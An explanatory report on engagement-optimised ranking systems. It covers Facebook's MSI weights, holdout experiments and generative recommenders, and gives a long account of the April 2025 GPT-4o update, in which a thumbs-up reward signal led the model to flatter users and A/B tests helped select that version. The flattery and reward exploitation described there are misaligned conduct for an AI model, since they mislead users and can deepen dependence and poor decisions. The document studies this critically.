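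Courts may yet make Meta bear more of the external cost. Rhode Island sued the company in October 2026, alleging that it profited from scam ads and that its AI advertising tools sometimes helped the scammers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). One ad in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state wants penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers and the return of Meta's profits from the ads.

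Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed an earlier proposed class action against Meta. The suit alleged that Meta's AI tools had enabled investment schemes on Facebook, but the judge ruled that federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims.

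## Recommender systems tuned for engagement

AdLlama learned from clicks how to word an ad. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that each person sees, have relied on clicks and similar signals for much longer. The older ones scored items that people had already made and generated nothing themselves, so a mistake meant showing someone the wrong item, not writing something false. They are useful evidence here because firms have tested them on millions of people, and a few of those tests ran long enough to reveal harms that a two-week test would miss.

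### How a weighted sum orders a feed

A recommender predicts how likely a user is to take each of several actions on an item, such as liking it or commenting on it. It multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The items with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe a sum of this kind as the core of a typical ranking system, though a real one often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Their paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

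Suppose that a feed contains three posts and that a like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment has weight 3 | Score if a comment has weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Local news story | 12% | 2% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Political argument | 4% | 4% | 0.16 | 1.24 |

Raising the weight on comments reverses the ranking, even though the predictions stay the same. The argument ranks first once a comment counts for more than about 5.3 times as much as a like. Insults and congratulations both count as comments.

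Weights can also be negative. X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its feed in January 2026. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), the scoring favours posts that a user will probably like and penalises those likely to make the user block someone. If 1% of viewers would block the person who posted the political argument, and a block had a weight of −100, the post's score would fall from 1.24 to 0.24, putting it at the bottom. A platform can therefore include harm to users in its ranking if they report it by pressing a button, but few do. In a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

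Ranking posts by predicted engagement gives platforms a large measured gain in the time users spend on them. In 2020, researchers moved some users to a mostly chronological feed, and over the next three months those users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The chronological feeds also contained a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources, 70% larger on Facebook, because the normal ranking scored posts for quality as well as engagement.

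### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would give priority to interaction between friends and family. He said that research had linked passive viewing, especially of video, to lower well-being, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes internal documents that show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

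Facebook measured the success of the change with a points system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly than before and daily user numbers mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

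Facebook's researchers surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. The researchers later reported in memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new system rewarded. Publishers and political parties had also adapted to the system. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that divisive posts did well while news videos and articles about animals or self-care struggled. He had a stake in the matter because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen, but Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint in a memo.

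Facebook accepted some fixes and refused or delayed others. Its data scientists traced part of the problem to a term that raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these issues, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A drop in MSI could therefore block a change that reduced harm, much as a drop in revenue could in the documents on scam ads. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

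In 2017, Facebook began to give each emoji reaction, including "angry", five times the weight of a like, and staff warned at the time that this could favour spam and clickbait. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that the company planned to reduce the weights in 2019 but abandoned the plan at the last moment, then cut them to 1.5 likes in 2020. It eventually set the weight of "angry" to zero. According to documents that Nieman Lab (2021) summarised from the Washington Post, users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change. The old weight had apparently brought no worthwhile gain in activity. A staff member quoted in The Hill's article said the 2019 plan failed because of caution about treating emotions differently. That explanation does not fit well with the idea that firms tolerate harm because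 a test has shown them a benefit.

The "angry" reaction may have mattered less than the headlines implied. The Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often, so "love" had far more influence on the feed as a whole. But "angry" could still have strongly affected the posts that drew the most anger, and the results of cutting its weight to zero suggest that it did.

Lowering the scores of harmful posts afterwards was less effective than changing the weights. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems classified as harmful, but a few posts scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even with half that score.

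Facebook rejected the Journal's account. Clegg, the company's vice president of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that it did not systematically ignore inconvenient research, and that some of its researchers' proposals had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. In a note to staff printed in GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* (2021), Zuckerberg asked why a company that put profit above people would make a change it knew would lead people to spend less time on Facebook. He added that advertisers do not want their ads beside angry posts.

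The documents show that Facebook accepted a fall in time spent to protect interaction and daily use, which it considered more important to the business. The fall is therefore evidence against the view that the company was simply maximizing time on the site. The documents also show that by 2020 its managers knew of the harm and were weighing fixes against their effect on meaningful social interactions (MSI). Ignorance can explain the first year or so of the policy, but not the refusal to extend a fix that had already worked for civic and health posts.

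### What Twitter users said they wanted

People may comment on divisive posts because they enjoy them, and if so, engagement ranking gives them what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this by asking Twitter users about individual tweets (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the two sets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether it was political and whether they wanted to see tweets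 like it.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's choices and the chronological ones in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
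| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than the ones a chronological feed would have shown them. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, and time spent on angry political tweets would have counted toward that gain.

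Milli and colleagues also ranked the roughly 20 tweets per person by stated preference and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement one, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly changed. Ranking by what people say they want would thus reduce anger and partisanship but might also show people less from the other side. However, the researchers had only a small pool of tweets, about half of them picked by the algorithm.

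The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and each survey covered only one moment. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm had already affected which accounts people followed and what those accounts had learned to post.

To use stated preferences without surveying everyone, platforms ask a small random sample of users about particular posts and train a model to predict how others would answer. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used such surveys, though one said the correlation between its predictions and the real answers was only about 0.2. Even so, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test in 2020 when Facebook factored predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" into its ranking of political posts.

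### Tests long enough to show slow costs

A platform normally runs an A/B test for one or two weeks before it launches a ranking change. A long-run holdout is a group of users who stay on the old version after the launch. They differ from other users only in which version they have had, so a gap between the groups that appears months later is an effect of the new version. Collis notes in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and uses a holdout group to measure their combined effect over a longer period.

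In at least two cases, a ranking change had opposite effects on engagement in the short and long term, so a decision based on early figures would have been wrong. Facebook once removed several quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. At YouTube, watch time fell by 0.5% in the three weeks after the company lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, but by three months it had risen above that of the holdout group.

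Google developed a method to separate the effect of what users have learned from the effect of the ads they are currently seeing. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied whether people who see poor search ads learn to ignore ads altogether, a habit known as ads blindness. This habit is hard to detect in an ordinary test because a group shown more ads will click on more of them straight away, and seasonal swings in this immediate effect can easily be larger than the slow change in behaviour.

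The Google team first showed both groups identical ads after the test ended, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. This gave no answer until the test was over, so the team added a second comparison. Each day it showed the new version to a fresh set of users who normally saw the old one, for that day only. These users saw the same version as the main test group that day, but only the main group had had weeks to get used to it.

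The effect of learning grew quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following the curve

effect after t days = L(1 − e^(−kt))

where L is the final effect and k is the speed of learning. If half of the effect takes 60 days to appear, for example, a two-week test catches only about 15% of it.

Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) report in *Focusing on the Long-Term* that people became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the relevance of the ads they had seen and the quality of the pages those ads led to. They used this finding to build a model that predicts long-run effects from measurements available in a short test. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. It also cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

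Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran an even longer experiment. From June 2014 to April 2016, it assigned random groups of its mobile listeners to nine levels of audio advertising. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, analysed the results for almost 35 million people. The group with the most ads heard about 5.0 an hour, and by the final month it was listening for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group. The group with the fewest ads heard about 2.7 an hour, and by the final month it was listening for 1.8% more hours than the control group.

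These differences took 12 to 15 months to stabilize. In the first month, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by the end it reduced listening by 0.07%. A one-month test would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the reduction. Most of the lost listening came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or stopped altogether, not from shorter sessions.

A drop in listening three times as large as expected does not necessarily change the decision about whether to play more ads. One more ad per hour was about a 28% increase for the average listener. It reduced listening by 2.1%, so Pandora would still have played roughly 25% more ads in total. The change also raised the share of listeners with a paid, ad-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points. Whether the extra ads were worth it depended on what advertisers would pay for them, and the researchers' agreement with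 Pandora barred them from publishing a cost-benefit analysis.

Pandora could not have measured the effects of more ads from its existing records. One standard method, which compared the same listeners over time, overstated the effect on listening hours by a factor of three. Other records suggested that more ads would reduce subscriptions, but more ads increased them.

Long-run measurement can also help a firm earn more from its users. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening again took over a year to stabilise. Goli and colleagues note that the company could use the results to redistribute ads among listeners and earn more from subscriptions without losing advertising profit, but that this might leave listeners worse off.

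A click on a notification also does not prove that the notification was useful, because the person might have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram had stopped choosing notifications by predicted click-through rate and instead estimated how much difference each one would make. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Many of the clicks that the old system had counted as successes were evidently worth little to the company, and the notifications had interrupted users.

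### What a holdout costs and what it misses

A holdout usually has a small direct cost. If a new version earns 2% more and a firm with $10 billion in annual revenue keeps 1% of its users on the old version for a year, it gives up about $2 million. It also has to keep the old software running and wait for the result. Hohnhold and colleagues call long studies expensive and slow. Their own studies usually lasted about three months and gave them very few data points for their model.

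Small firms have more difficulty detecting small effects. Each of Pandora's test groups had about 1.8 million people, which gave a standard error of roughly 0.23% for listening hours. With 18,000 people per group, the standard error would be ten times larger, at 2.3%, and a firm could not distinguish an effect of 2.1% from random variation.

Even a very large holdout group cannot reveal a harm that affects people inside and outside it equally. For Facebook's 2018 change, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a holdout group that had gone without it for six months. Another comparison found that the new ranking had increased the number of very satisfied users by 0.5%. But when a Polish party makes its posts more negative, people in the holdout group see those posts too, so comparing the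 groups misses much of the harm. Google's tests had the same limitation, since comparing users could not show how advertisers or other websites would respond.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority of users. A change of 1% across all users may be a change of 10% for a tenth of them, and videos about dieting that are harmless to most viewers may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. If the harm makes people use the product more, a holdout experiment that measures only usage will record it as a benefit.

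In the Google and Pandora studies, the slow harm would fall on the firm itself, as lost clicks or lost listeners. A holdout lets a firm measure that kind of harm, but it gives the firm no new reason to care about effects on others, such as the tone of Polish politics.

### Generative recommenders

In a conventional recommender, one model finds candidates and others rank them. A generative recommender replaces some or all of these models with one that produces item identifiers one after another, much as a language model produces words. It still picks from existing videos or products. Identifiers that match nothing in the catalogue are easy to filter out, so the typical mistake, as with a conventional recommender, is a poor choice rather than a false statement.

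Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published a series of live tests of its system OneRec. The first paper, *OneRec* (2025), reported 1.68% more total watch time in a test on 1% of the main page's traffic. Later that year, the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) gave results from feeds with 400 million daily users in Kuaishou's main app and a lighter version. The generative model alone only matched the old system. When a reward model selected among its suggestions, time in the app rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in the lighter version. For someone who spends two hours a day in the main app, 0.54% is about 39 seconds, but Kuaishou considers even a 0.1% rise statistically significant.

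In a one-week test by its developers, the next version increased likes, follows and comments, but views of cold-start videos, new ones with little viewing history, fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the lighter one, according to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). The drop first hurts people who post new videos, and it might later hurt the company if they stop posting. In *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), a team added a component for such videos and tested it for seven days in Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil. The cold-start measure rose by 2.09%, time per device by 0.37% and the number of users who returned after a week by 0.19%. The comparison was with an earlier OneRec model, so the result does not show that new videos regained the views they had lost to the generative system in China.

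Other tests focused on sales. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day test in part of Kuaishou's local-services business and puts the gain at hundreds of millions of yuan in annual revenue, more than five times the computing cost. At the online retailer Shopee, *UniRec* (2026) raised clicks per page view by 5.37%, orders by 4.76% and the value of sales by 5.60%. These gains are much larger than those in the video feeds. Orders are also closer than clicks to what a shop wants, though they don't account for later returns and complaints.

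The main results in these papers measure time spent, return visits, interactions, clicks and revenue. They don't include surveys of users' trust or checks on the accuracy of recommended videos. Some of the papers infer satisfaction from behaviour instead. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2025), which describes another Kuaishou model, treats a 0.515% rise in likes over five days as evidence of "enhanced user satisfaction". *UniRec* infers something similar because clicks rose more than conversions, although the value of sales rose more than clicks. Milli and colleagues' results show why inferring satisfaction from behaviour is risky, at least for political posts.

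Some developers are moving away from relying on clicks alone. *HGenPush* (2026), a generative system for Kuaishou's notifications, is trained on what people do after they open a video as well as on clicks. Compared with a version trained only on clicks, it increased playing time by 0.43% and the share of videos watched to the end by 0.90%. Its first version also brought in 0.126% more daily users than the system it replaced. These measures give a fuller picture of viewing than clicks do, but a false video that people watch to the end still counts the same as a true one.

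The older evidence applies fairly directly to generative recommenders, because the firms still use short tests and similar metrics. Their tests of five to ten days are far shorter than the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adjust, though a company may keep a holdout group without publishing the results. The evidence applies less directly to systems that generate the text or video they show, because that content can itself be wrong, and training on a measure such as watch time, or a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, could reward the error. This might depend on the model, as in El and Zou's simulated social media, so a firm would have to check the content to find out.

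## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

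OpenAI explained the decision in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Other details come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### Four kinds of check

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes separately, combined them into a single model, and put that model through four kinds of check:

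- Offline evaluations score the model on fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics, coding and chat.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced employees talk to the model and judge how it behaves.
- Safety evaluations mostly test whether malicious users could cause direct harm with the model, though some cover its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A bad result can block the launch.
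- A small A/B test compares thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage.

OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to block launches. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but no release test tracked it, so OpenAI could not use it as a guardrail metric. Anthropic, a rival company, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

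### How the ratings weakened the restraint on flattery

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, which Meta also used for its ad-writing model. OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI believes that the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes in the update, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

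This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the total score, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering answer wins whenever thumbs make up more than 37.5% of the total. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

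In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, AI researcher Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it. He argues that when training combines several rewards, the model improves on whichever is easiest to raise. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when people rate answers to their own questions. Other raters would have less reason to enjoy praise for the asker's idea.

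### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version called HH stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Neither OpenAI nor the Times published the size of the gain.

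Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had identified the problem before the launch but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results.

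OpenAI says it had to choose between good test results and its testers' subjective impressions when deciding whether to launch the update. It launched because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions, known as vibe checks.

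The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend. Late on Sunday, it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

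The rollback did not entirely remove the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It did so even though Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for many of these cases, and such reports cannot establish how far any version was to blame.

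OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. It did so after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. A small A/B test would probably miss a modest rise in signs this rare.

### Why people give flattery good ratings

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both the appeal of flattering advice and its effects. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases.

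The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one of them, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. Compared with people who talked to the condemning version, those who talked to the endorsing one:

- rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again;
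- felt 25% more in the right;
- were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Measuring thumbs-up ratings or return visits would record the first of these effects as a success and miss the other two. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who does not rate the answer. When participants wrote letters to that person, 75% of those given non-sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

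The experiment compared two extremes. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) quote the instructions for the critical version, which treated the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may simply have disliked being condemned. The experiment also measured whether they intended to return, not whether they did.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) suggests that flattery appeals to users only up to a point. The study tested GPT-5.4-mini without instructions and with instructions that made it objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it to improve their emails.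 They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the two sycophantic versions scored no better than the uninstructed one. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed modest differences.

People also differ in whether they want a sycophantic AI. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed user discussions and found serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9% of them, though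 some users valued the validation.

These experiments make it plausible that flattery helped HH win its A/B test, but they do not prove it. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, and users may have liked those changes.

### Selection by A/B test

A company that releases only the model versions that keep users coming back will tend to select for any trait that has this effect, which can include flattery even if nobody intends it. Ranking a feed by engagement has a similar effect on posts, but here the company is selecting the model that writes the answers.

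The size of the effect depends on how closely flattery and retention go together. Suppose that a team picks the best of n candidate versions on retention, and that the correlation between retention and flattery among the candidates is ρ. If both are normally distributed, the winner's flattery will on average exceed that of the candidates by

ρ × m(n) standard deviations

where m(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For five candidates, m is about 1.16. With a correlation of 0.3, the winner is therefore about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. Ten rounds, each starting from the previous winner and with the same spread of candidates, would add up to about 3.5 standard deviations if nothing else pushed back.

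This pressure is weak for a single release. Choosing one version out of five conveys at most 2.3 bits, whereas training on ratings can use feedback from vast numbers of conversations. OpenAI teams that examined HH concluded that its training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. The A/B test probably did not create the flattery, but it helped choose the flattering version and then gave managers a reason to release it.

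Retention can also rise because a model has become more useful, which is how OpenAI interprets an increase. But heavy use is not a reliable sign of benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This might be because people who were already struggling used it more.

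A company can select against flattery too, if it measures it. OpenAI did this with its next major model.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the post-mortem, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as issues that could block a launch. It said it would block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B ...". It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to spot checks, let some volunteers try models before release, and announce even subtle updates.

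The clearest progress was on sycophancy tests. In training GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests. On the offline test, where lower scores are better, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. Training a model to lower a sycophancy score can improve the score more than it improves the model's honesty. The A/B figures are better evidence because they come from a random sample of answers to real users, but they could have the same weakness if OpenAI graded those answers the same way.

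OpenAI later tested for related harms. For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. By April 2026, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it was simulating conversations in which the user's replies depended on what the model had said. Such conversations can reveal problems that appear only after many exchanges.

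OpenAI also announced small changes more openly. When it adjusted the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, Altman called the update "Not a huge change", The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. In August 2026, OpenAI publicly explained an update that made the tone of GPT-5.6 more consistent.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches, because a company has little reason to publicise a model it decided not to release. OpenAI has released models despite worse results on some tests. GPT-5.5 had higher rates of some kinds of deception than its predecessor and lower rates of others. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspected false positives caused by its removal of personal details from the test conversations. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored lower than GPT-5.2 Instant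 on tests involving self-harm (0.895, down from 0.923), sexual content and graphic violence. These tests do not measure sycophancy, and some of the differences may be noise. Neither launch clearly broke the promise, because the post-mortem set no threshold for blocking a release.

### A testing gap or a commercial incentive

Lambert reported that many respected people in AI thought OpenAI had made GPT-4o flattering on purpose and had withdrawn the update only because of the backlash. He disagreed, calling the flattery a simple error in training and evaluation. People who shape model behaviour at several AI companies had told him that they were not thinking about user retention at all. He also pointed out that longer use raises OpenAI's costs.

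But the people who train a model may not be the ones who decide which version to release. OpenAI's product team tracked whether users came back each day, and the company chose to launch a version that did well on that measure. Lambert's evidence makes it less likely that OpenAI deliberately planned to flatter users, but it does not rule out that commercial pressure influenced which version the company chose.

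The pressure was more visible in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month Altman also said that ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend, and users can now choose a personality for it. In May 2026 OpenAI made its default model more accurate and more personal, which could increase people's reliance on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A more accurate model with a better memory could also bring people back without flattering them.

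The lack of a test for sycophancy explains the launch itself better than a wish to retain users does. OpenAI had no such test at the time, withdrew the update within days, and greatly reduced the problem once it had a test and trained against it. Tokenfeed, a small news site, reports that OpenAI also retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite petitions from users who called it their "best friend". A company that cared only about retention would have had reason to keep the model.

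The commercial incentive better explains why OpenAI had detailed figures on whether users liked the model and came back, but none on whether it flattered them. OpenAI lacked those figures even though its own guidelines discouraged flattery and a competitor had been testing for it for three years. The incentive also makes the fix less secure, because OpenAI may face the choice between candour and daily use again with each new version.

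Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for allegedly making false claims about safety, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states cite the sycophancy of some of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents in these cases, the A/B test results for HH could become public.

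## AI-written answers in Google Search

Google shows AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, to anyone whose search triggers one, whereas people choose to open ChatGPT. AI Overviews usually appear above all the links on the results page. Google launched them in the United States in May 2024 and now offers them in more than 200 countries and territories. A newer option, AI Mode, replaces the results page with a conversation. Google has published many figures on how much people use these features but very little on how often the answers are wrong, so most evidence on errors comes from outside the company.

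### How an overview is made

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe the process from Google's own documentation. Google's systems first judge whether an overview would add anything to the ordinary results and whether it is likely to be good. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes a summary based on web pages that the search system has retrieved, and attaches links to pages that should support it. Working from retrieved pages makes the model less likely to invent things, but errors can still enter in three ways:

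- A source may be wrong. Google gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that conflicted, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.
- The model may misread a good source. Asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism site but named the Neuse instead of the Little River.
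- The model may add a claim that none of its links support. One overview said that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival, but no linked page mentioned AXS. Such a claim may be true, but a reader cannot confirm it from the links.

Xu and colleagues measured how often the linked pages fail to support the text. In March and April 2026 they entered 55,393 trending searches. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. An AI model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the linked pages. It found that the pages supported 89.0% of the claims, 7.0% appeared on none of the pages, 2.7% contradicted a linked page, and the pages disagreed with each other on the remaining 1.4%. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

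The 11% figure for claims without clear support is probably too high. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would drop to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers fetched the pages.

Better sources alone would not fix the problem, because Xu and colleagues found little relationship between how credible the sources were and how accurately overviews reported them. The linked sites were already more credible than the average result on the first page, though slightly less credible than the top three results.

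### What Google's figures measure

Google's most quoted figures count users. AI Overviews had more than 1 billion monthly users by the third quarter of 2024, Search Engine Journal reported, and 2 billion by July 2025. These numbers measure exposure, since people see an overview without asking for one. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users by July 2026. People originally had to choose AI Mode, but Google had recently merged it with AI Overviews, so this figure may also include people who did not seek it out.

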